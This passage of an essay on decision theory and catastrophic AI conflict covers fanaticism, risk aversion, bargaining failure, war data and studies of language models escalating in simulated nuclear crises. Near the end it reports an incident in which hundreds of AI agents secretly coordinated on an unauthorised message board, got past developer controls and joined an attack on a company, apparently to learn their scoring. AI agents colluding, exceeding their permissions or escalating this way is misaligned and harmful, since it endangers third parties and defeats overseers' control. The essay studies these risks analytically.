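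Thresholds have a more basic problem, which is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely someone describes it. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and a terrible conflict has a chance of one in 100,000, so the funder should take it into account. If the conflict could begin in a thousand different ways, each with a chance of one in 100 million, and she lists them separately, she will ignore every one. Merging risks has the opposite effect. A government that considers a thousand such hazards together will act, even though a thousand agencies that each watch one of them would do nothing.

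Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking all the outcomes from worst to best and ignoring the two ends, except to break ties. With a threshold of one in a million, the funder would ignore the worst millionth and the best millionth of cases. How she divides up the outcomes in between makes no difference.

But the repaired rule still gives an astronomical harm just below the threshold less weight than a trivial harm just above it. A hazard's weight also depends on what else could go wrong. If nothing worse is possible, the conflict worth −10^15 falls in the ignored tail. If an unrelated, even worse disaster has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, that disaster fills the tail, and the conflict gets its full weight. It is hard to see why a worse danger should make this one worth preventing.

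### A limit on how bad things can get

Another way to avoid this problem is to set a lower bound on utility, so that a mugger gains nothing by naming a harm beyond it. Suppose the funder treats no outcome as worse than −1,000,000. The conflict valued at −10^15 then has an expected harm of only 0.0001 points, and removing two fifths of that harm is worth 0.00004.

Someone who puts a floor on how much a harm can count must be almost indifferent between some enormously different harms. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate the equivalent problem for goods with a coin flip, which can be reversed to cover harms. One option gives 10^10 years of misery on heads and an hour of happiness on tails. The other gives 10^80 years of misery on heads and an hour and one second of happiness on tails. If 10^10 years of misery is already close enough to the floor, the extra misery counts for less than the extra second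 of happiness, and the person should choose the second option.

A floor on the value of the whole world also brings back the dependence on distant events. If the funder learned that other galaxies contained immense suffering, she would have to conclude that the world was already near the floor and that an AI conflict here would hardly make it worse.

Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical that there is a limit to how bad things can be. Someone can accept a limit on how good things can be without accepting this one. She would then reject long shots at vast benefits but still give up almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of a bad enough disaster.

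### Why risk aversion makes the problem worse for harms

A funder who wants a lower limit on utility has to become risk-seeking about very bad outcomes. If the limit is −1,000,000, she would prefer a coin flip between losing nothing and losing a trillion points to a certain loss of 600,000, because the trillion-point loss counts as 1,000,000 and the average loss from the coin flip is then 500,000. This preference is odd if she wanted to prevent conflict out of caution.

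Risk aversion requires a utility function of the opposite shape, in which each further point of loss lowers utility by at least as much as the one before. A function with that shape everywhere has no lower bound, so anyone who uses it is fanatical about harms if outcomes can get worse without limit, as losses do in Weitzman's original model. The same function can level off for gains, which would protect its user from fanaticism about goods.

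Buchak's rule has a similar effect. Suppose again that *r*(*p*) = *p*² and that the funder can gain or keep 6 points for certain. The table shows how large a good or a harm with a probability of one in ten billion must be before she gives up those points to pursue the good or avoid the harm.

| Rule | Size of good | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 6 × 10^10 | 6 × 10^10 |
| Risk-weighted, *r*(*p*) = *p*² | 6 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^10 |

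The good has to be ten billion times larger than under expected value, because squaring makes its tiny probability far smaller. The harm only has to be half as large, since its weight roughly doubles. A risk-averse funder is therefore harder to exploit with promises and easier to exploit with threats. (As Beckstead and Thomas point out, Buchak's rule doesn't remove fanaticism about goods either, because a large enough good still wins.)

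Greater risk aversion moved prevention from second place to first at a 1% chance of conflict, but it also gives more weight to the remote scenarios that many people think a sensible rule should ignore. This makes it an awkward basis for putting prevention first.

### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) tries to keep most of the sensible recommendations of expected value reasoning without its extreme implications. He relies on stochastic dominance, which compares options by their chances of reaching each level of value.

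On its own, this principle rarely ranks one option above another. For example, neither a certain loss of 6 points nor a tiny risk of an enormous harm dominates the other. But the total value of the world also depends on countless things that the funder can't affect and is very uncertain about. A certain loss of 6 points makes the world fall short of a given level of total value only if it would otherwise have reached that level by less than 6 points. If the background uncertainty covers a vast range, the chance of this is tiny. An enormous harm can make the world fall short even if it would otherwise have reached the level easily. If, for every level, the risk of enormous harm is more likely than the certain loss to make the world fall short, accepting the certain loss dominates running the risk.

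The smaller the probability of the harm, the more uncertainty this takes. Wilkinson gives a condition for the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very fat tails. Half the probability lies within one "scale" of the centre, and the scale must be at least *v*/*ε*, where *v* is the certain amount at stake and *ε* is the probability of the extreme outcome. With 6 points at stake and a probability of 0.4%, a scale of 1,500 points is wide enough, as long as the harm is large enough. A harm of −1,000 is too small, because the gains option then has the higher expected value. The prevention programme reduces the risk of the worst conflict by 4 in 100 billion, and with that probability the scale has to be 150 billion points.

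Wilkinson reports that Tarsney bases his estimate of the real uncertainty on how many inhabited planets there might be. Tarsney argues that this uncertainty is enough to make the option with higher expected value dominate in many gambles with a probability of at least one in a billion, and probably in gambles with much smaller probabilities. Where it isn't enough, neither option dominates and the funder may choose either. She would therefore have to follow expected value for moderate probabilities but could ignore sufficiently small ones.

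The background supports a gamble on a vast good only if it includes some chance that the rest of the universe is extremely bad, but it supports paying to avoid a vast harm only if it includes some chance that the rest is extremely good. An estimate that allowed for both would cover the funder's case, but one in which life elsewhere is always miserable wouldn't. Her obligations would also depend on astronomy, which is close to what Wilkinson finds absurd in his Indus Valley example.

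*Against anti‐fanaticism* (Tarsney 2024) argues that rejecting fanaticism in every case conflicts with three plausible principles: that preferences don't run in a circle, that a minimal form of dominance holds, and that any outcome could be better or worse. According to *Summary*, an online guide to the paper, he thinks sceptics should instead adopt "permissivism", on which preferences are incomplete and neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. A permissivist funder could put preventing the worst conflict first without being irrational, but couldn't say that others must do the same.

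The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, responding to Beckstead and Thomas in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), argues that people may set formal decision theory aside when it leads to paradox or bad results. This would let the funder dismiss the mugger without solving the puzzle. But she would still need a way to tell which dangers are too improbable to include in her calculations, which is the question a threshold was supposed to answer.

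### The chance of conflict and the chance of affecting it

None of this is an objection to the original worked example, where conflict has a 1% chance and the prevention programme averts it in 0.4% of cases. But in practice, either probability could be tiny without the other being tiny.

Suppose conflict does have a 1% chance, but the funder's grant removes only a millionth of that risk. Her grant then has a one in 100 million chance of averting a conflict, which is worth about 0.00001 points. Prevention could beat gains only if conflict were worse than about −600 million points. She would be relying on a tiny probability of an enormous benefit even though conflict itself was fairly likely.

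The 1% chance of conflict in this case is well above a threshold of one in a million, so even a minute reduction in that chance gets full weight. The conflict worth −10^15 has a chance of one in ten billion, so it gets no weight, even if the programme would remove the risk completely.

Applying the threshold to the funder's own effect instead could leave the whole 1% risk in place, even if a million grants like hers would together remove it, because every funder would ignore her own contribution. It would also rule out the $10 million programme that passed Shulman and Thornley's ordinary cost-benefit test with a one in 65 million chance of averting a global catastrophe. A small chance of making a difference is therefore a poor reason to call a project fanatical when the danger is substantial and many people share the work of reducing it.

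The funder can also leave out remote possibilities to see how much of her case depends on them. In the earlier lognormal model with a sigma of 2, conflict has a 1% chance and an average value of about −7,400. If she drops the worst conflicts, which together have a one-in-a-million chance, the expected harm falls by only about 4%. The average is then about −7,100, still far beyond the −1,385 at which prevention overtakes gains. With a Pareto distribution and a tail index of 1.1, the same cut would remove about 43% of the expected harm. Where the average loss is infinite, any such cut would make it finite.

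So a heavy tail doesn't by itself make the argument for prevention fanatical. If prevention still ranks first after the funder drops the most improbable conflicts, she can reject fanaticism and keep her ranking, provided that the chance of conflict is near 1% and the programme reduces it. If prevention ranks first only because of the conflicts she dropped, she has to accept negative fanaticism or find another reason to give such remote dangers so much weight.

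## Which outcome is worst, and where caution then points

Each cautious rule requires a separate judgement about which outcomes are worst. Maximin, conditional value at risk and Buchak's rule all depend on how outcomes rank from worst to best, and a precautionary principle applies only to harms that someone already considers serious. In the worked example, conflict is automatically the worst outcome because it is the only bad one, but in reality other outcomes could be as bad or worse.

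### Four people with different priorities

Other candidates for the worst outcome include human extinction, permanent tyranny, and suffering on a vast scale without any conflict. As an example of the last, DiGiovanni describes an interstellar civilization that exploits sentient minds to carry out its computations.

Suppose conflict and these three rivals each have a 1% chance of happening, and a grant can move 0.4 percentage points of probability from any one of them to ordinary cooperation, which is worth +100. The table gives invented values for four people.

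| Outcome | Cares most about people alive now | Cares most about freedom | Cares most about suffering, expects conflict to be short | Cares most about suffering, expects AIs to carry out threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic conflict | −1,000 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −20,000 |
| Extinction | −1,500 | −1,500 | −100 | −100 |
| Permanent tyranny | −500 | −3,000 | −3,000 | −3,000 |
| Vast suffering without conflict | −100 | −1,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 |
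| **Top priority** | Extinction | Tyranny | Suffering without conflict | Conflict |

The first person gets 6.4 points of expected value from a grant against extinction and 4.4 from one against conflict. Becoming more risk-averse won't change her mind, because moving 0.4 percentage points of probability out of a worse outcome stochastically dominates moving them out of a milder one. Only the fourth person puts conflict first. She shares the third person's ethics but disagrees with the third about what AI systems would do in a conflict.

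Values can even reverse the direction of caution. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013) considers disasters such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war from the viewpoint of a pure negative utilitarian, who cares only about reducing suffering. Most such disasters would leave survivors and make war more likely. Countries at war might rush to build AI instead of compromising over it, which could lead to far more suffering later. The author therefore thought even a negative utilitarian might want to prevent these disasters.

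In a note added in 2015, the author was less hopeful about this argument, because some of the disasters have a real chance of killing everyone. A survey cited in the essay gave median estimates of 10% for an engineered pandemic that kills more than a billion people and 2% for one that causes extinction. Most people would see the 2% as the best reason to prevent pandemics. For the author it was a reason to stop supporting work against extinction risks other than AI, since a negative utilitarian sees extinction as an end to suffering. (AI was an exception because most AI systems that replaced humanity would probably spread suffering through space themselves.)

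### A risk-averse argument for extinction

Pure negative utilitarianism is a rare view. Richard Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion from values that many longtermists hold, by changing only the decision rule. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, relies on four premises:

- The value of a future is the total pleasure that people experience in it minus the total pain.
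- The right choice is the one that the correct decision theory recommends, given those values.
- The correct decision theory is Buchak's.
- Efforts to secure a long, happy future also make a long, miserable one more likely, because they make every long future more likely.

He imagines a donor who can keep the money, give it to a charity that works for a long, happy future, or give it to one that works for a painless end to humanity. One unit of value is a year of extremely happy human life, so ten billion people living for a billion years could produce 10^19 units.

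| Future | Value | Chance if the donor keeps the money |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A gift to the happy-future charity lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 and raises the other three chances in proportion. A gift to the other charity does the opposite. The happy-future charity is clearly better in expected value, adding about a billion units, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one.

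With these four futures, Buchak's rule gives an option the value

*u*(miserable) + *r*(*p*₁) × [*u*(extinction) − *u*(miserable)] + *r*(*p*₂) × [*u*(mediocre) − *u*(extinction)] + *r*(*p*₃) × [*u*(happy) − *u*(mediocre)],

where *p*₁ is the chance of extinction or anything better, *p*₂ the chance of the mediocre future or better, and *p*₃ the chance of the happy future.

Suppose *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5. Someone with this attitude values a coin flip between 100 units and nothing at about 35 units, which is cautious but not extreme. The weight on the happy future falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 32 million. The weight on the miserable future rises from one in 10 million to about one in 6.7 million, nearly five times the weight on the happy one. Making both futures slightly more likely then does more harm than good. The donor should therefore prefer keeping her money to funding the happy-future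 charity, and should prefer funding the painless-end charity to both of those options.

Pettigrew extends the conclusion to people who aren't risk-averse. He imagines a climber leading a group of eight, all roped together, who has to decide without consulting the others whether to attempt a dangerous section. Three of them would want to turn back. He thinks she should turn back, and infers that anyone who exposes others to serious harm should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Since most people are risk-averse, everyone might then have to choose as a risk-averse person would.

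He doesn't tell anyone to act on this. He expects many readers to take the result as proof that one of the longtermist's assumptions is wrong, and he is agnostic about what to conclude.

### Rejecting the values, the rule or the estimates

One reply is that the best future is more good than the worst future is bad. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, considers whether art and knowledge might add value to a happy future beyond the pleasure people take in them, while nothing equally bad would be added to a miserable one. To reverse the result, the happy future would have to be worth about 2.9 times as much as he assumes if the exponent is 1.5, and about 900 times as much if it is 2, so this reply works only for someone who is mildly risk-averse. Pettigrew also finds such changes to the values a little ad hoc.

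Another is to reject Buchak's rule and return to expected value. Besides the money pump, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, give an example that makes the rule look odd. There is a 30% chance that every civilization becomes a dystopia, worth −100 per planet, and a 70% chance that every one becomes a utopia, worth +100. Someone with *r*(*p*) = *p*² considers this gamble worse than an extinct planet, worth 0. Humanity can either die out now or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting it prevent a civilization on a second planet before dying out itself.

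Dying out now scores −2, which is better than the −15.5 for waiting. Waiting scores lower because the delay adds a middling outcome, which takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. But waiting might spare the second planet a gamble that she thinks nobody should take. That would give a person who only wanted to prevent suffering a reason to wait, so caution about risk and concern about suffering can lead to opposite choices.

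Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that a donor should adopt other people's attitudes to risk. They suggest that the climber should turn back because people shouldn't impose serious risks of harm on others without consent, a principle that doesn't require giving extra weight to the most cautious people's attitudes. Future people raise a further problem, because a choice can affect which attitudes to risk they will have. Suppose you can have a child now or a different child later. The first would grow up cautious and be either very happy or very unhappy. The second would grow up to love risk and would certainly be fairly satisfied. Whichever child you have, their attitude to risk would have favoured the other choice.

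The estimates are easier to challenge. In the first model, no ordinary degree of risk aversion would favour extinction if the chance of the miserable future were below about one in 100 million, instead of one in 10 million. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* uses different numbers, under which the happy-future charity raises the chance of misery by a third as much as it raises the chance of happiness. The result then reverses at an exponent of only about 1.08. Pettigrew calls these probabilities very speculative, and nobody has evidence that could distinguish one in 10 million from one in 100 million.

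The practical conclusion fails even if all four premises are true. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that a donor who fears a miserable future can work directly against its possible causes, such as permanent totalitarianism or war. Whatever one's attitude to risk, reducing the chance of misery by a given amount is better if it makes a middling or happy future more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. They also think that people could realistically hasten extinction only by violent or destructive means, which would make life worse for any survivors. These are convincing reasons not to pursue extinction, but they don't show that a risk-averse person should work to prevent it.

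### What this means for preventing conflict

This is awkward for a funder who defends conflict prevention on grounds of risk aversion. In the worked example, prevention ranks above gains once the exponent passes about 1.35. In Pettigrew's first model, extinction becomes preferable at about 1.41. A funder with *r*(*p*) = *p*² is well above both thresholds, so she can't accept the first result and dismiss the second as requiring absurd caution.

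However, she can point out that the good outcomes differ in probability. In the worked example, the good future has a 99% chance, so risk aversion barely reduces its weight. In Pettigrew's model, nearly all the good lies in a future with a one in 100,000 chance, and an exponent of 1.5 makes its weight about 300 times smaller than its probability. Her argument holds if reasonably good futures are common, but not if most of the value she hopes for lies in an unlikely utopia.

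She also has to consider what happens if she prevents a conflict. The worked example assumes that ordinary cooperation follows. Suppose instead that one in a hundred futures without conflict ends in permanent tyranny, and that conflict rules tyranny out by destroying civilization. Prevention then makes tyranny slightly more likely. With *r*(*p*) = *p*², damage-limiting becomes better than prevention once tyranny is about 9.5 times as bad as conflict, provided that milder conflicts don't lead to tyranny either. Once tyranny is about 109 times as bad, prevention becomes worse than keeping the money.

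If the winner of a war between AI systems would probably establish a permanent tyranny, the case for preventing the war is stronger, because prevention would reduce both dangers. The funder can't use risk aversion to determine which of these accounts is true.

### When a precaution creates another danger

Sunstein objects that precautions carry dangers of their own, so the strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. A regulator who delays a new drug, for example, protects people from side effects but leaves patients untreated. He argues that the principle seems to provide clear guidance only because people focus on one of the dangers.

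The philosopher Daniel Steel defends the principle in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He argues that a precaution must be proportional, which means it must be consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it doesn't also recommend against it under the same standards of evidence and harm. Efficiency means choosing, among consistent precautions, those with lower costs and fewer side effects. If a version of the principle rules out every option, it is too sensitive and should require stronger evidence or more serious harm before it applies.

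Training AI systems to give in to threats could prevent fights but could also reward extortion, so the principle seems to forbid both doing the training and not doing it. To resolve this, the funder can apply Steel's test and ask whether the evidence that the training would encourage serious threats is as good as the evidence that it would prevent serious conflicts. Giving one government or company enough power to stop everyone else from fighting raises the same problem. It fails the test if permanent tyranny is as credible a danger as the conflict it would prevent.

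Steel answers the charge that precaution always leads to paralysis. But the funder still has to decide which harms are serious enough to count, and the four people in the table would disagree about that. A person who cares mainly about freedom would see concentration of power as a catastrophe in itself, while another might see it as an acceptable tradeoff.

### Why catastrophes can't be judged one at a time

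Even people who agree on values can go wrong by evaluating each danger separately. The economists Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society may do best not to avert some catastrophes, even when averting each one would pass a cost-benefit test on its own.

In their simplest case, each of two catastrophes is certain to halve consumption at a future date unless society averts it. Consumption is otherwise 1, both today and at that date. Averting one catastrophe costs 35% of whatever consumption there is at each date. Welfare at each date is −1/*C*, where *C* is consumption, so a given loss lowers welfare more when people are poorer.

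| Catastrophes averted | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Averting exactly one of the two catastrophes is best, even though each project looks worthwhile on its own. Society would give up as much as 40% of consumption to avert either catastrophe, and each project costs 35%. But paying for the first makes people poorer, so they feel the second sacrifice more. They would then give up at most 33% of their remaining consumption to avert the second catastrophe, which is less than the 35% it costs.

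The threat of a second catastrophe also makes averting the first more valuable. If there were only one, society would pay at most 33% to avert it, not 40%. The second would leave people poorer, so they have more reason to protect what remains.

Doing the most important project first and then considering the rest can also fail. In an example from Martin and Pindyck, society would avert the first of three catastrophes if it could avert only one, but does best by averting only the second and third. Greater risk aversion can also mean averting fewer catastrophes. If there are many small catastrophes, and averting each is worth 2% of consumption and costs 1.5%, society should avert about 17 when the risk-aversion parameter is 2 but only 6 when it is 4, because each further sacrifice hurts more.

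Martin and Pindyck accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for a few projects that are small compared with the economy, so a single research grant doesn't create this problem. A government that planned to stop AI conflict, pandemics and climate change at great expense would have to consider all three together.

Catastrophes that nobody survives can interact in another way that does affect a small grant. Suppose that after every conflict the funder prevents, there is a 50% chance that something else ends civilization, an outcome also worth −1,000. Preventing a conflict then leads to an average outcome of −450 instead of +100. Her programme still averts conflict in 0.4% of cases, but adds only 2.2 points instead of 4.4. Preventing conflict would therefore be worth more if someone else reduced the other danger.

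### What would settle the ranking

Agreement on values would settle part of the dispute. If everyone accepted the fourth person's values and her belief about threats, conflict would come first in the table under any rule that respects stochastic dominance. But people have long disagreed about how to compare extinction with suffering, or survival with freedom, and a funder has to decide before they agree.

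She can instead look for ways to reduce conflict that don't make any rival catastrophe worse. People who disagree about which outcome is worst could all welcome a programme that turned some conflicts into ordinary cooperation and changed nothing else. Safe Pareto improvements are attractive partly because they are meant to have few side effects. But these people wouldn't all put such a programme first, because someone who cares most about extinction would still rather spend the money on preventing extinction.

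People with different values have more reason to put a programme first if it reduces several of the dangers at once. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2013 essay suggests that political compromise might do this, because less war would mean less pressure to build AI recklessly. The author thought that promoting compromise directly would be more useful than averting other catastrophes. The main evidence is that the United States began the Manhattan Project during the Second World War, and that India, Pakistan and Israel developed nuclear weapons amid conflicts with their neighbours. These cases support the claim that war speeds up dangerous technology, but they are weaker evidence that research on bargaining between AI systems would also make extinction or tyranny less likely.

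## How likely and how large catastrophic AI conflict might be

A funder who knows which outcome she considers worst still needs to estimate the chance of catastrophic conflict and its average harm. In the worked example, prevention ranks above pursuing gains if the chance is above about 1.35%, or if the average conflict is worse than −1,385. Evidence about the harm comes mostly from human wars, and evidence about the chance comes from bargaining theory and from experiments with AI models.

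### Why rational agents might fight

Fighting destroys things, so two sides can usually both do better by settling. Suppose AIs A and B dispute a resource worth 100, each would win a fight half the time, and fighting would do 10 worth of damage to each. A fight is then worth 40 to each, and both do better with any split that gives each more than 40. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight anyway, and his answers apply to AIs too.

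Private information is one cause of conflict. Suppose A doesn't know whether B is weak and would win half its fights, or strong and would win 80% of them. A strong B expects 70 from a fight, so it refuses any smaller offer. A can offer 70, which either kind of B would accept, and keep 30. Or A can offer 40, which only a weak B would accept. A then keeps 60 if B is weak, but gets only 10 from the resulting fight if B is strong. If the chance that B is strong is 10%, the low offer is worth 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 10 = 55 to A, compared with 30 for the high offer. A therefore does best by making the low offer, which leads to a fight one time in ten. A strong B can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, because a weak B would say the same.

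Another cause is a promise that nobody can enforce. Suppose the two are equally strong today, but B will soon be able to win nine fights out of ten. B would promise an even split, since 50 is better than the 40 it would get from fighting now. But once B is stronger, a fight will be worth nothing to A, so B could demand everything. A expects B to break its promise, so A attacks while a fight is still worth 40.

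Better technology might solve both problems, but the ability to make binding commitments can also cause fights. For example, two AIs might each commit to demanding 60% of what they are dividing before seeing what the other has done. All of these explanations also assume that both sides would rather settle. An AI that had learned to value its rival's losses for their own sake might prefer to fight.

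### Whether they would find a way out

AIs powerful enough to fight a catastrophic war might also be clever enough to avoid one. They could reveal how strong they are by letting a trusted auditor inspect their code, or build successors that can't break a promise. The more destructive a war would be, the more reason they would have to take such steps. This argument is strong, and someone convinced by it could accept every explanation above and still put the chance of catastrophic conflict far below 1%.

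There are three main replies. First, the tools for avoiding conflict may be dangerous to adopt early, since an AI that shows its code to a rival also reveals its weaknesses. Second, it may be too hard to verify how a complicated program would behave in every relevant situation. Third, inspection and binding promises don't help if the parties have already committed to incompatible demands, or if one of them wants to fight.

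Alignment might also prevent most of these wars, since an AI that does what its overseers want would try to avoid a war they don't want. But the AI could misunderstand them, or make an irreversible bargaining decision before they noticed. Work aimed specifically at conflict is useful only if alignment wouldn't be enough to prevent conflict, or if the work could still help when alignment fails.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) accepts much of the optimistic argument. DiGiovanni writes in its agenda that safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) "will likely be used by default", though he thinks this is arguably not overwhelmingly likely. He doubts that general progress in AI will necessarily produce careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. He also notes that AIs might adopt SPIs only after a conflict has broken out. He cites single combat between champions as one historical precedent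 for SPIs, although he plans to discuss important differences too. Rivals have sometimes used this less destructive substitute for battle, but armies have often fought anyway.

Saying that AIs would "likely" use an SPI is too vague to settle the funder's choice. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a dispute that could turn catastrophic, and that an SPI would make it harmless. If the AIs use one 90% of the time, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5% and pursuing gains ranks first, but at 70% the chance is 1.5% and prevention ranks first.

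### How large human wars have been

The computer scientist Aaron Clauset studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018). He measured each war by its battle deaths and fitted a power law with an exponent of 1.53 to the wars with at least about 7,000 deaths.

The exponent of 1.53 describes the density, meaning how common wars of a particular size are. The tail index, which describes how common wars above a particular size are, is one lower, at 0.53. Because the tail index is below 1, Clauset's curve has no finite average. It also means that wars at least ten times as deadly as a given size are about 30% as common as wars of at least that size. Mistaking 1.53 for the tail index would put that figure at about 3%.

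Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb reached a similar result in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016), using 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years. Their exponent does describe the tail, and they estimated it at roughly 0.4 to 0.7, again too low for a finite average. But a war can't kill more people than exist, so they adjusted for the size of the world's population. This gave a finite average, considerably larger than the average of the recorded wars.

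A rough calculation with Clauset's exponent shows how much such a limit matters. If the curve starts at 7,000 deaths and stops at 8 billion, the median war kills about 26,000 people and the average war about 5.6 million. Around 95% of that average comes from wars deadlier than the Second World War, the largest in the data. If the curve stops at 800 million instead, the average falls to about 1.9 million. The data aren't enough to estimate where the curve should stop.

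### Applying the war data to AI

If −1,000 in the worked example is the value of a typical catastrophic conflict, and conflicts between AIs vary in severity even a fraction as much as human wars do, the average catastrophic conflict would easily be bad enough for prevention to rank first. This is the best empirical support for the heavy-tail argument.

Data on human wars are still weak evidence about the size of AI conflicts. Human wars end partly because soldiers tire, money runs out and the public turns against them. An AI conflict might lack these limits and spread further, or it might end in seconds with little damage outside a few data centres. Battle deaths also leave out most of what concerns people who work on s-risks. A heavy tail is a reasonable starting assumption for AI conflict, but there is no good reason to expect the same exponent as for human wars.

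The war data also can't show how likely conflict is. A list of wars omits the disputes that states settled peacefully, so it doesn't show how often bargaining fails. Even the trend in human wars is uncertain. Clauset found that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it was statistically distinguishable from chance variation.

### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

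Experiments with language models bear more directly on how AIs behave in a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises an early example, a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, tended to escalate in simulated disputes between countries, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action. Those models are now long out of date.

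A newer study, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, modelled loosely on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had committed. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

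At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
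| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

(King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the same percentage for something else. Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and posturing, in 95% of games, and at least one side did so in all of them.)

No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing. Threats rarely worked. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

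GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline but in all of its games with one. When it played against itself in a crisis over an alliance, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios.

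### What the simulations leave out

The rules of Payne's game favoured escalation. The side that took the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but one side's territorial gain was always the other's loss, so a model playing to win had little reason to seek a settlement. The refusal to concede in Payne's game is therefore weak evidence about the bargaining failures that worry CLR, in which both sides would prefer a settlement to a fight.

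Payne's game also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident. *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique, objects that accidents always made actions more severe and happened 46 times in the 21 games. Accidents caused two of the three full strategic nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme in both cases, so its 14% in the table comes entirely from accidents. Payne reports this too, but he still describes GPT-5.2 as willing to go that far.

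Other researchers have seen more restraint. An article in War on the Rocks describes an informal simulation of a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states that set their own agendas. The states avoided war, and avoided it again after one received new tactical nuclear weapons. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that Payne's results offer limited insight into how real crises escalate.

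Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a very different method in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models single multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, based on 151 expert-written scenarios involving real countries. They varied the questions and ran each one five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of answers but chose to make nuclear threats in 8% to 22%.

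This isn't a replication of Payne's study, because the models had no opponent and no series of turns. The two results are also less contradictory than they look, because a low rate of nuclear use per decision can still be dangerous if an AI makes many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nuclear weapons would be used in 47% of the games.

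The models were also inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% the runs split between nuclear and non-nuclear answers. The combined rate of nuclear threats and nuclear use averaged 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of these differences may be strategically appropriate, since countries have different nuclear policies. They also cite Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

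These studies show that current models can escalate badly and that a single test isn't enough to trust their restraint. They can't show how often future AIs would fight when they had good reason to settle.

CLR plans tests that are closer to that question. DiGiovanni wants to find out whether models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs, fail to suggest an SPI when one is clearly advisable, or make high-stakes decisions without first looking into SPIs. The tests would progress from conversations to negotiations between AI agents, possibly including Payne's simulation. The agenda reports no failure rates. DiGiovanni thinks unambiguous failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he isn't sure how well evidence from current models will transfer to future ones. In his informal experience, current models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even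 with substantial background material.

### Conflict, collusion and miscoordination

AI agents can cause harm together without being in conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, distinguishes three kinds of failure. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two rescue drones search the same street. Conflict happens when agents fail to cooperate because their goals differ. Collusion happens when agents cooperate in a way that people don't want.

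The attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 was closest to collusion. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how they would be scored in the evaluation.

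The agents in this incident were working together, so it wasn't a breakdown of bargaining. It is good evidence that AI agents can coordinate without permission and get past their developer's controls. That should make people more worried about collusion, but it is hardly evidence that AIs will fight each other. Agents that cooperate this readily might also find it easier to settle disputes, although those working for rival states would have less in common.

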